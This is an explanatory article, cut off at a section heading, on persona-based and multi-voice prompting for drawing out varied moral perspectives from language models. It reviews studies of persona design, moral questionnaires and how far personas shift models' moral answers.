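# Persona-based and polyphonic prompting for eliciting varied moral perspectives from language models

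## What persona-based and polyphonic prompting are

Persona-based prompting means telling a language model to answer as a described person, role or moral outlook, such as a hospice nurse or a utilitarian (someone who judges acts only by the welfare they produce). Polyphonic prompting uses several such voices to address the same question, either side by side or in response to each other. Researchers and designers use both methods to get more than one moral perspective from a model that otherwise tends to answer moral questions in one recognisable way.

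### How a model comes to have a default answer

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses "prompt" for instructions that people give a model in ordinary language. A persona is one such instruction. In chat products, the company usually places a system prompt before the conversation, where the user doesn't see it, and the model treats it as standing instructions for everything that follows. A persona can go in the system prompt or in the user's own message.

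Because the model draws from probabilities, the same prompt can yield different replies on different runs. A setting known as the sampling temperature controls how different. If the model gives candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a model must answer a moral question "yes" or "no", and at a temperature of 1 it gives "yes" a probability of 70%. That probability rises to about 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 60% at a temperature of 2. Temperature changes how often the model gives its less likely answer, but it adds nothing to the prompt that would favour one moral outlook over another. This is one reason to try personas instead of raising the temperature.

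Developers build language models in two stages. In pre-training, they fit the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any voice. Post-training then adjusts the model to answer requests helpfully and safely. Two common techniques are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the second technique implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a reply that puts honesty first and 40 prefer one that puts kindness first, a model rewarded for pleasing raters does best by putting honesty first nearly every time, rather than 60% of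 the time.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) traces a chatbot's character to design decisions that include the training data, the system prompt and the "constitutions" or "model specs" in which developers set out the values a model should have. Most products end up with one friendly, helpful assistant. The default answer is the one that assistant gives when nobody has assigned it a persona.

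A default answer can still present more than one side. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared a small open model, Llama 2, before and after post-training on 434 short controversial questions, with five replies to each. They scored the overlap in word stems between replies to the same question, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the post-trained one, while the average reply grew from 37 words to 412. They then used GPT-4 to sort each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, which could change from run to run, while the post-trained model mostly gave both sides and did so consistently. Content that appeared only in the base model's replies was mostly low quality.

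*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reports that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adopting other people's subjective judgements and narrows their replies to a few when a question has many valid answers. Base models are easier to steer but follow instructions poorly. Persona prompting depends on both steerability and instruction following.

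### One voice per call, or several in play

A persona prompt is text, placed before the question, that assigns the model a persona. Suppose a dying patient has asked a nurse to keep his prognosis private, and the patient's daughter asks the nurse how long he has. A researcher might send the question with the line "You are a hospital chaplain with thirty years' experience", record the reply, then send the same question with a different persona. Each call (one prompt sent, one reply received) uses one persona. The model stays the same, but changing the text before the question changes the probabilities of the words that follow.

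Polyphonic prompting has a language model answer the same question in several distinct voices. The simplest version asks for several labelled answers in a single reply. A user can also collect replies from separate calls and put them side by side, or let the personas respond to one another. For example, in ADEPT, a panel described on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, about six personas debate the rationing of medical treatment and then vote.

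"Polyphonic prompting" is a descriptive label for this family of methods rather than the name of one standard method. Much of the relevant work uses other terms, such as "multi-persona systems", "deliberation" or "debate". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses "polyphonic" in an unrelated sense, to describe the many overlapping mechanisms inside a model that together produce a single answer. Ghosh and colleagues reserve the related term "multi-agent system" for autonomous agents that divide up a task, possibly with separate tools and memories, whereas a multi-persona system presents several perspectives to a user. The same model typically generates all of those perspectives, which raises the question of whether they are really separate voices.

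### Polyphony and the single author

The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin took the term "polyphony" from music and applied it to Dostoevsky's novels in a 1929 book, which he revised in 1963. Lunacharsky (1929), reviewing the first edition, quoted its definition: "a multiplicity of independent and unblended voices and minds". According to Bakhtin, the author of an ordinary novel knows more than the characters and uses that extra knowledge to decide what their lives and opinions mean, whereas Dostoevsky gives a character's view of the world the same weight as his own.

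Bakhtin illustrates polyphony by contrast with Tolstoy's story "Three Deaths" in extracts printed in *The Bakhtin Reader* (1994), by Bakhtin, Medvedev and Voloshinov. The story tells of the deaths of a noblewoman, a coachman and a tree. The noblewoman and the coachman know nothing of each other's lives, and only the author, standing outside, compares the deaths and gives each its meaning. Bakhtin imagines that Dostoevsky would have made the two characters aware of each other's lives and had their truths confront each other, organising the exchange without giving a final judgment. By that standard, a chatbot reply that lists three positions and closes with a reconciling paragraph is closer to Tolstoy's approach than to Dostoevsky's.

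One objection to polyphonic prompting is that if one model writes all the parts, there is still a single author. Duque-Pereira and Moura make this point about chatbots in general in their 2025 essay *AI chatbots and the simulation of dialog*. They examined GPT-4.5's answers to questions on school topics and found that even answers presenting different points of view reconciled them. They call this "algorithmic monologism", in which many voices pass through one filter trained to avoid conflict. *Dialog-IA*, an article that also starts from Bakhtin, adds that a model trained on many people's words has no voice or consciousness of its own, so any dialogue with it is a simulation.

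But Dostoevsky also wrote all the parts. Bakhtin saw this difficulty and answered that "to create does not mean to invent". A thought has its own logic, and an author who takes a character's position seriously has to follow that logic. Dostoevsky also drew on ideas he had heard or read in the Russia of his day. A defender of polyphonic prompting can similarly argue that the method needs distinct considerations, which don't have to come from distinct minds. Barristers, for example, write out the other side's best argument before a trial. In the nurse's case, the patient's claim to privacy and the daughter's need to prepare herself both bear on the decision, and a reader can weigh them without knowing who or what wrote them.

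This reply seems right, but it answers only the part of the objection about consciousness. It doesn't answer the empirical part, that one model may give every voice the same conciliatory position, in which case the distinct considerations never appear. The reply also doesn't make agreement among personas evidence for their shared answer. If six personas run on one model all tell the nurse to stay silent, the model's own leaning may explain all six answers. And the reply doesn't help someone who wants to know what actual nurses or daughters believe.

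### Representing people and widening the considerations

Personas can be used to represent what real groups think or to widen the range of considerations before someone makes a decision. Discussions of personas often conflate these two aims. A hospital that wants to forecast how its staff will receive a new disclosure policy has the first aim, while an ethics committee drafting the policy may have only the second.

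Representation and widening call for different tests. A test of representation has to compare the personas' answers with the nurses' own answers to a survey. A test of widening has to check whether the output contains relevant considerations that the default answer lacked and whether they withstand scrutiny. An argument that no nurse in the survey gave would count as an error in the forecast, but it might be the most useful argument the committee receives. Conversely, the committee could learn almost nothing from personas that match a staff in 95% agreement.

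Sorensen and colleagues supply a finer vocabulary, with three senses in which a model can be pluralistic.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance. Researchers measure Overton coverage as the share of real people's viewpoints that a model's output represents.

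*Steerable pluralism* means that a model, when given a question and an attribute such as a value, a school of thought or a group, should reply in a way that faithfully reflects that attribute. Persona prompting is an attempt at this. What counts as faithful depends on the attribute. An ethical theory may permit only one answer to a dilemma, but the members of a religion usually disagree among themselves, so a single reply "as a Catholic" can at best reflect the views of some Catholics.

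*Distributional pluralism* means that a model gives each answer about as often as a given population would. If 30% of the population would say "yes", the model should say "yes" about 30% of the time. This approach requires choosing a population and having data on it, and it reproduces harmful opinions as faithfully as any others.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how the tests differ using an invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton test checks whether the reply covers the supported positions, which are to expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. A steerability test checks whether the model can coherently put people with limited mobility first when told to. A distributional test compares how often the model gives each position with how often the public holds it, say 50%, 30% and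 20%. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Even a perfect distributional match can hide errors about particular groups. In a second invented example, two equally large groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two figures. Option A's overall share is 50% for both the people and the model, but the model is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

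Matching a distribution always serves representation, and so does steering when the attribute is a real group. Widening is closest to Overton pluralism, but how close depends on the definition. For Sorensen and colleagues, evidence alone is enough to include an answer. Wu and Bodhwani require viewpoints that people have supported or validated, which excludes good arguments nobody has yet made. Their survey gives some idea of where research effort has gone. Of the 38 entries they coded from 29 papers, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 concern steerable pluralism, and only four concern the range of views.

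### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Many experiments on moral personas compare numerical scores, often from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed for human respondents. It has 30 scored items, six for each of five "foundations" of moral concern. Harm covers suffering and care for the vulnerable; fairness covers justice, rights and equal treatment; loyalty covers concern for one's own group; authority covers respect for rank and tradition; and purity covers sanctity, disgust and degradation.

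For half of the items, the respondent rates how relevant a consideration is when deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One harm item reads "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". For the other half, the respondent rates agreement with moral statements, also on a six-point scale. The score for a foundation is the average of its six items, so a persona that returns 5, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 5 on the harm items scores about 4.3.

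To use the questionnaire on a model, a researcher gives the persona prompt, presents an item and records the model's rating. Repeating this across personas yields five-number profiles that are easy to compare with each other and with human data. A rating shows how much weight a persona puts on suffering in general, but little about what it would advise the nurse or why. Because the questionnaire's considerations are fixed in advance, it is reasonable for studying steering but poor for finding out whether personas raise new considerations.

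## How personas are written, sampled and put to the model

To get several moral perspectives on one question, a researcher must choose a type of persona, select particular personas, write each one out as text, and add the question with an instruction about how to answer. Only the persona should change from one prompt to the next. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), for example, the prompts name a country, list demographic details or describe a person's values, but are otherwise the same.

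### The question and the answer format

An invented dilemma can serve as the fixed part of the prompt:

> Luis is applying to rent a flat. He has asked Dana, his former flatmate, to tell the landlord that he always paid his rent on time. Dana knows that he missed two months last year, after he lost his job. He is working again. Should Dana tell the landlord what Luis wants her to say? Give your reasons, then answer yes or no.

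The answer format requested at the end of the prompt affects what the researcher can learn. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked models for a rating from 0 to 5, followed by their reasoning. A model writes its reply in order, so unless it reasons before replying, the explanation comes too late to affect the rating. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, asked for only a number when testing moral judgement, and Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, asked for a lettered option. These formats make it easy to count many answers (Costa and colleagues made 30,000 requests per model), but a number or letter alone doesn't include the reasons for the answer.

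### Demographic lists and short lives

The commonest kind of persona is a list of demographic attributes. For Luis's case, one might read:

> You are a 46-year-old woman. You were born in Portugal and still live there. You are married with two children. You finished secondary school and work full-time in sales. Your income is about average. You are Roman Catholic.

Lee and colleagues used prompts much like this one, with eleven attributes that included income, education, occupation, ethnic group and religion. Such a list is easy to vary one attribute at a time and to compare with survey data. But none of these attributes is relevant to whether to mislead a landlord for a friend, so the model can only draw on what its training text associates with people of that description or give its default answer.

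The demographic prompt in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tells the model to answer from the respondent's personal perspective "without claiming the profile determines their beliefs". This caution is a sensible guard against caricature, but it leaves open what should determine the beliefs, since the model has no other information about the respondent.

Short life descriptions add some individuality. Many come from PersonaHub, which *Polypersona* (2025) describes as a collection of a billion personas that Tencent AI Lab curated from web data. Costa and colleagues drew 100 of them, including "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora" and "a hardcore fan of the Real Salt Lake soccer team". In the same style, a persona for Luis's case could be:

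> You are a retired bus driver who organises the street's summer barbecue and still writes letters to old colleagues.

Most of the 100 descriptions name a job, a hobby or a fandom and contain no explicit moral view, so the model supplies one. One persona is a sceptical statistician who worries about misreading the results of a data-analysis technique. Averaged across models, this persona scored 2.91 out of 5 on concern for harm in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, compared with 4.11 when the models had no persona. There is no obvious reason for a careful statistician to care less about suffering. A stereotype of the cold, analytical scientist could explain the drop, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

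Persona collections have kept growing. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records that share a scheme of 1,290 attributes. For moral questions, the number of attributes matters less than whether any of them are relevant to the dilemma.

### Ethical theories and institutional roles

An ethical-theory persona leaves out the person and gives the standard of judgement directly:

> Answer as a utilitarian. The right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Honesty and friendship matter only through their effects on welfare.

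This gives the model a premise to reason from, and a reader can check whether the answer follows from it. The prompt still leaves room for disagreement, because it doesn't specify whether to judge Dana's single false statement or a general practice of giving false references. The single statement might do more good than harm, while the general practice might make all references worthless.

The prompt deliberately doesn't list the people affected, so if the model mentions the applicant who would lose the flat to Luis, the persona may have added that consideration. If the prompt had already mentioned the applicant, the consideration would have come from the researcher. In another helpful design, *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) tells a model to endorse a moral value such as utilitarianism in one condition and to reject it in another. If the model gave the same answer and the same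 reasons in Luis's case under both instructions, the persona would have little effect.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, propose prompting social roles in place of personas. They use "persona" more narrowly than it is used here, for the imitation of a type of person. A role, for them, is a position in an institution, with duties and limits. Their example is a hospital, where a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate differ in what each can treat as a relevant concern or a valid justification, as well as in their opinions. They want a role description to cover at least six things: the position, the domain where it applies, its obligations and constraints, the evidence it may use, how it stands towards other roles, and when it should give way, object or pass the matter to someone else. A role prompt for Luis's case that covers all six could be:

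> You are an adviser on tenancy applications and references at a tenants' advice charity, and Dana is your client. You owe her confidential advice and must not help anyone make a false statement. Rely on housing law, the charity's guidance and what Dana tells you. You do not represent Luis or the landlord, and you should question any claim of theirs that Dana passes on. If she could face legal action, refer her to the charity's solicitor.

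This prompt gives the model much more information than "You are a housing adviser" does. It also determines much of the answer, because the adviser can't recommend the lie. The role can add practical detail, such as the legal risk to Dana or a truthful reference that explains the missed payments. Ratto and colleagues recognise that choosing roles is a governance decision, and they want systems to record why a role was activated and whether anyone contested it. Their paper proposes the six-part description but doesn't test it, so it provides no evidence that the description works better than a job title.

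### Constitutions and the need for a placebo

Developers use constitutions, or written lists of principles, to train models, but anyone can put one in a prompt. For *EigenBench* (2025), researchers drafted constitutions with the help of language models, starting from an existing list where possible. Their deep ecology constitution builds on eight principles by Arne Naess and George Sessions, and their conservative one builds on ten by the American writer Russell Kirk. Starting from a published list lets readers see where the values came from, although a model that helps with the drafting may soften them.

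Some principles specify what an answer must include, not what it should conclude. One in *Reflect* (2026) requires the perspective of the least advantaged party, and another, attributed to the Lakota, requires advice to cover consequences for seven generations. Such principles suit the aim of widening the considerations, but they leave open how they should be applied. In Luis's case, the least advantaged party could be Luis or a poorer applicant who competes with him.

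*Encoding Values* (Balaji, Nema and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the Creative AI track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compared seven constitutions of similar length, each with ten principles. Five had moral content: intersectional feminist, ecological justice, Ubuntu (a southern African ethic that centres on people's interdependence), Indigenous sovereignty and universal human rights. The sixth was neutral, and the seventh was a placebo made of random adjectives. The researchers tested each constitution on four models with the same 100 questions, which covered everyday advice, policy, moral dilemmas and rewriting tasks. They collected one reply for each combination, 2,800 in total.

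The placebo is a control, needed because any added text can change a model's answer. Suppose a model tells Dana not to lie in 70% of runs with no added text, 80% with ten principles made of random adjectives, and 85% with an Ubuntu constitution. The length and format of the text then explain all but 5 of the 15 percentage points gained with the constitution.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared the effects of adding demographic details and irrelevant text to a prompt. Irrelevant text sometimes changed the answers more than demographic details did, but the effects of the demographic details were more systematic, with particular attributes moving the answers in particular ways. A large change is therefore weak evidence that a persona has worked, and a consistent change in the expected direction is better evidence.

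In Encoding Values, the moral constitutions consistently brought replies closer in meaning to the constitution's source tradition and improved a language model's ratings of their authenticity, helpfulness and safety, without raising toxicity. The placebo, made of random adjectives, brought no improvement. The pattern held across all four models, and the effects were strongest on morally charged tasks. This is good evidence that a constitution's content matters, but weaker evidence that the moral judgement changed, because a reply can move closer to Ubuntu by adopting its vocabulary while giving Dana the same advice. The placebo also can't separate the effect of Ubuntu from the effect of earnest moral language in general. A researcher would have to check whether the Ubuntu constitution moves replies towards Ubuntu more than the human-rights constitution does.

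A constitution also has less effect where a model already scores well. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions and scored their replies on the four principles common in that field. Scores for beneficence, the duty to do good, were high at baseline and hardly changed, while those for autonomy and justice started lower and changed most.

### Cultural and language cues

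A researcher can also vary the culture that a prompt suggests, or the prompt's language. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, wrote several variants of a question, each with cues from a different culture, and pooled the answers. The basic prompts gave the model a role such as a Chinese-speaking assistant. The enhanced prompts added a name, a birthplace and a favourite food, which amounts to a small persona. They ran both kinds of prompt once entirely in English ("multicultural") and once with each prompt in the matching language, which was English, Chinese or Japanese ("multilingual").

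One of their tests used statements about social norms on which between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret". The model picked one of four options, two agreeing and two disagreeing, each with a different reason. The researchers collected three answers per method and measured their spread as entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i. They divided H by its maximum, so that 0 means the same choice every time and 1 means the widest possible spread. For comparison, they also ran three English prompts with no persona and three with "random personas", such as a nightclub security guard.

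| Model | No persona | Random personas | Enhanced cultural cues, in English | Enhanced cultural cues, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.079 | 0.166 | 0.280 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.167 | 0.304 |
| Llama 70B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.304 |
| Llama 8B | 0.094 | 0.143 | 0.164 | 0.471 |

Multilingual prompting beat random personas on every model. But Wang and colleagues deliberately kept cultural information out of the random personas, so the result doesn't show that multilingual prompting beats personas in general. The persona in the third column has a culture and speaks English. On GPT-4o and Llama 70B, it accounts for about 85% of multilingual prompting's gain over random personas, and translation adds little. On the two smaller models, translation accounts for most of the gain.

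The spread is also hard to interpret by itself. A small model that misreads a Japanese question will spread its answers too, and on Llama 8B, raising the temperature alone gave 0.236, more than the random personas did. Wang and colleagues did check competence with translated maths problems and found accuracy similar to that with English prompts, with drops of around 5% on GPT-4o and Llama 70B. GPT-4o wrote the four options in advance, so the experiment shows models choosing more evenly among supplied reasons, not finding new ones.

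Translating the prompts had a clearer benefit for factual accuracy. When the researchers asked for names of people in various professions, annotators could confirm 97 of 105 Chinese names when the enhanced prompts were in Chinese, but only 85 of 105 when the same prompts were in English. A persona that appeals to a culture's customs or sayings may also be more reliable in that culture's language.

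### Choosing which personas to run

There are usually far more possible personas than anyone will run, so researchers have to choose a sample. Lee and colleagues used 200 per questionnaire and drew each attribute at random, with every value equally likely. With eight options for religion, that yields about 25 personas for each, which makes comparisons between groups more reliable. But the draws ignore how attributes go together in real lives. One persona was a 33-year-old man, born in Macao and living in Italy, who ran a farm and had the highest income level but no schooling beyond early childhood education. Lee and colleagues accept this because they wanted to see whether varied attributes shift a model's answers and didn't claim to reproduce a population.

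Odd combinations are common when there are many attributes. Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes and removed 856 (43%) as incomplete or contradictory. They ruled out a five-year-old accountant, for example, but allowed a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. Removing profiles can also make the groups unequal again, since a rule against married or employed children leaves fewer children in the sample.

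Sampling personas from census or survey data mirrors a population instead, but small groups barely appear. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) drew racial categories from US Census shares, which are 1.3% for American Indians and 0.3% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. A sample of 200 personas would contain, on average, fewer than three people from the first group and fewer than one from the second, with a 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 55%, chance of containing nobody from the second. Survey researchers handle this by oversampling small groups and then giving each answer from those groups less weight in the totals, and the same method works for personas.

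Correct shares don't guarantee realistic people either. The audit drew each attribute independently, so the chance of a combination is the product of the separate shares. If 15% of a population is under 25 and 20% is retired, independent draws make 3% of the personas retired people under 25. Avoiding this requires the joint distribution, meaning how often the attributes occur together. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) takes joint distributions from census data and has a language model invent every other detail of each persona's life. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) uses "silicon sampling", taking demographic profiles from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. That keeps real combinations but limits the persona to what the survey recorded. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a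 Catch* (2025) argues that existing large datasets are too fragmented to rebuild whole, realistic people.

Two other approaches put less weight on demographics. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) selects personas so that the model's answers to a personality questionnaire, taken together, match people's answers. *Persona Generators* (2026) tries to cover the whole range of possible opinions, however rare or hostile.

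To predict what tenants would tell Dana, a researcher needs personas with realistic combinations of traits in realistic proportions. *MetaPersona* (2026) warns that careful prompting can't make up for a set of personas that misrepresents the population. If the aim is instead for Dana to hear considerations she has missed, covering a wide range of views matters more than realism, and 200 demographically accurate personas with no stated views could easily be worse than five well-chosen moral positions.

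### Why disagreement has to be specified

*PERSONAWEAVER* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2026) tests whether varied characters for games and simulations hold varied views. Three models created 100 characters for each of ten settings, such as a small Texas town and a medieval port. The models invented some characters and adapted others from PersonaHub profiles to fit the setting. Each character then rated ten moral statements and answered ten conversational questions. Whatever their jobs and backgrounds, the characters overwhelmingly agreed with the statements and answered the questions directly, as a helpful assistant would.

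Qraitem and colleagues also asked for "a broad range of moral perspectives" when generating the characters. This added moral language to the descriptions, but the ones GPT-4o wrote still centred on compassion, loyalty and duty, and the answers stayed concentrated on agreement.

The researchers' own system, PersonaWeaver, assigns each character's moral outlook at random instead of letting the model choose it. With GPT-4o's help in drafting, they wrote eight moral positions and eight ways of reacting to questions, such as refusing or deflecting. For every character, the system draws one of each with equal probability and adds details of the setting. A model then repairs impossible combinations but must leave unlikely ones alone. With these characters, all three models gave answers that ranged across agreement and disagreement.

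The original clustering may not be a fault, since the ten statements include "You should not steal things from other people" and "It is bad to make lies", which most people would also agree with. The study has no human answers for comparison. The later disagreement is unsurprising because one of the eight positions is an instruction to cheat and deceive whenever that is advantageous. The experiment does show that explicit instructions produce moral disagreement on these statements, while varied biographies don't.

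For Dana, the kind of disagreement matters. A self-interested persona might tell her to lie because nobody will find out, which she hardly needs to hear. A better dissenting prompt would give the model a position that a thoughtful person could hold:

> You believe that people who have recovered from a bad year should not have to keep suffering for it, and that a landlord has no right to know about hardship that is over.

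However, the researcher must already know the dissenting position to write that prompt. The model can still develop the position and produce consequences the researcher had missed, but the disagreement itself came from the researcher.

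## How far a persona shifts a model's moral judgements

Telling a model to answer as someone else usually changes some of its moral answers, but how much depends on the persona. Lists of demographic details tend to have small effects, political labels larger ones, and descriptions of a moral outlook the largest. This ranking has exceptions, and the studies behind it used different models, questions and measures.

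### The inertia experiment

Lee and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) make the most detailed case that personas change little. They tested seven models: three versions of Claude 3, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model answered two questionnaires, with 200 random demographic personas for each questionnaire and also without a persona. The questionnaires were the MFQ and the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose 57 items measure ten values, including tradition and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature). Both offered six answer options.

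Lee and colleagues found that a model tended to give the same answer to a question whichever persona it had. For example, over 90% of the answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet expressed strong agreement that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. On average, about 60% of responses fell on a single option, and in some cases more than 95% did.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with two more sets of 200 personas. Each model's results correlated at about 0.99 from one set to another, which they took as evidence that the bias lies in the models and not in a particular set of personas. That is probably right, but the correlation is weaker evidence of inertia, because averages can stay the same even when personas change the answers a lot. Suppose a model gave every Muslim persona the top score on purity and every non-religious persona the bottom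 score. Two random sets of 200 would contain similar numbers of each, so their averages would still match. The correlation shows that 200 personas are enough for a stable average, while the stripes are better evidence that individual personas made little difference.

### Measuring inertia and steerability

To put a number on value inertia, Lee and colleagues used Shannon entropy, H, the same measure of spread that Wang and colleagues used for their cultural prompts. Measured in bits, H is at most log₂ 6, or about 2.585, for six options. The inertia index divides H by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means that the answers are more concentrated:

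I = 1 − H / log₂ 6.

Suppose one of six options gets 2% of the answers, a second gets 8%, a third and fourth get 45% each, and the other two get none. The four shares contribute 0.113, 0.292, 0.518 and 0.518 bits, so H is about 1.44 and I is about 0.44, or 44%. An index in the forties can therefore mean that two options account for 90% of the answers.

The second measure, steerability, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers without a persona, P, and the answers with personas, Q. If M is the average of the two distributions, then

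JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no options in common. If a model always chose the top option without a persona but chose it 45% of the time with personas, as in the example above, the divergence would be about 0.35.

The MFQ results, averaged over the seven models and three persona sets, were:

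| Foundation | Inertia index | Steerability | Answers on the two commonest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

Harm and fairness had higher inertia than the other three foundations in every model. The pattern for steerability was less regular, with exceptions in three of the six models for which Lee and colleagues list separate figures. GPT-4o, for instance, moved as far from its default answers on harm as on purity.

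Another weakness of the inertia index is that it pools the answers to all six questions about a foundation, so it mixes differences between questions with differences between personas. If a model ignored its persona but gave each of the six purity questions a different fixed rating, its pooled answers would spread evenly over the six options and its inertia index would be 0, the lowest possible score. The purity questions cover disgust, chastity and what God would approve of, so even one person might rate them very differently. Some of the gap between harm and purity could therefore come from the questions. Calculating the index for each question and then averaging would remove this problem.

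Steerability has a different limitation, because it compares the personas as a group with the default. Suppose a model chooses "agree" half the time without a persona, always with a religious persona, and never with a non-religious one. If the two groups of personas are equal in size, steerability is 0 even though the persona determines every answer. Measures that compare personas with each other, such as Costa and colleagues' score for moral susceptibility or Xiao and colleagues' tests for persona collapse, are better suited to finding such differences.

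### Religion and tradition

Lee and colleagues compared groups of personas on the values questionnaire, using three models (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command R+). They reported Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

The persona's religion had a very large effect on tradition scores (d = 1.42) and a fairly small one on universalism scores (d = 0.32). The average tradition score ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. The persona's sex made almost no difference to any value, with no effect above 0.17. So these models changed their answers when an attribute was plainly relevant to the value in question.

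The 1.42 is the largest gap between any two of eight groups, seven religious and one non-religious. Eight groups make 28 possible pairs, whereas sex makes only one, so religion had more chances to produce a large gap. Most of the difference is between having a religion and having none, since the seven religious groups' averages all fall between 3.76 and 4.32. One of the questions also asks how important it is to follow the customs of one's family or of a religion, and a non-religious persona can score low on it even if the model captures nothing subtle about how religion shapes morality. Lee and colleagues warn that the effect may partly reproduce stereotypes.

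### Whether the answers should have moved

Whether inertia is a failure to take on the persona depends on how much real people with the same attributes would disagree, and the inertia study has no human answers for comparison. Being 46, married and employed in sales does not give a person an unusual view of cruelty. Lee and colleagues accept this and argue that letting sex or income change a persona's concern about harm would be closer to discrimination than to representation.

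*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares six small open models with 1,282 Norwegian respondents, scoring each moral foundation from 6 to 36. The respondents also differed least on fairness and harm, though only slightly, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 4.2, compared with 4.5 to 5.0 for the other three foundations. Their average harm score was 26.7. Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on harm without a persona, so a persona could raise its score by at most 3 points.

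The answer format could also produce some of the inertia, since a lettered answer hides any difference between the personas' reasons. Lee and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of forced choice by ranking each model's values with and without personas, and the two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. This is further evidence that the personas left the models' priorities in roughly the same order. However, the comparison changed only the persona and not the format, so it can't show how the models would have answered in free text.

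Lee and colleagues' test of ordering has a similar problem. They were concerned that models might favour options in a certain position, but they shuffled the questions and left the options in place. The test used 60 personas and a model that the paper doesn't name. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the foundation scores before and after shuffling, but the five pairs of scores printed in the paper give only about 0.49. Relative to the average rating, harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14 and fairness rose from −0.29 to +0.04. Five pairs are too few to establish much either way, but changes this large don't support the claim that question order hardly matters.

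Andersen and Dichas reversed the rating scale, so that 1 became the highest rating and 6 the lowest. They used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences that are unusual among people, to measure how far each model's five scores were from the Norwegian average. Reversing the scale cut the distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B.

They also gave the models the persona of an adult Norwegian survey respondent who grew up in a Nordic welfare state and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. Averaged over both scale directions, the persona cut Gemma 4's distance from 3.65 to 2.05 and Qwen3-14B's from 6.26 to 2.37. Changing the direction of the scale mattered about as much as adding the persona. Because the persona asks for a moderate outlook, some of its effect may come from making ratings milder in general rather than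 from knowledge of what Norwegians think.

The same study shows that unchanging answers don't always reflect a moral leaning. Three of the six models failed a check based on two control questions with obvious answers. They tended to give flat or middling ratings whatever the question, which made their averages look like human averages. Personas hardly changed the ratings of two of these three models. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed the check 99% of the time with the normal scale but only 30% with the reversed one. Adding the Norwegian persona raised the pass rate on the reversed scale to 98%, so the persona had changed whether the model answered the questions sensibly.

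Lee and colleagues collected the models' answers between April and June 2024. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Political personas in driving dilemmas

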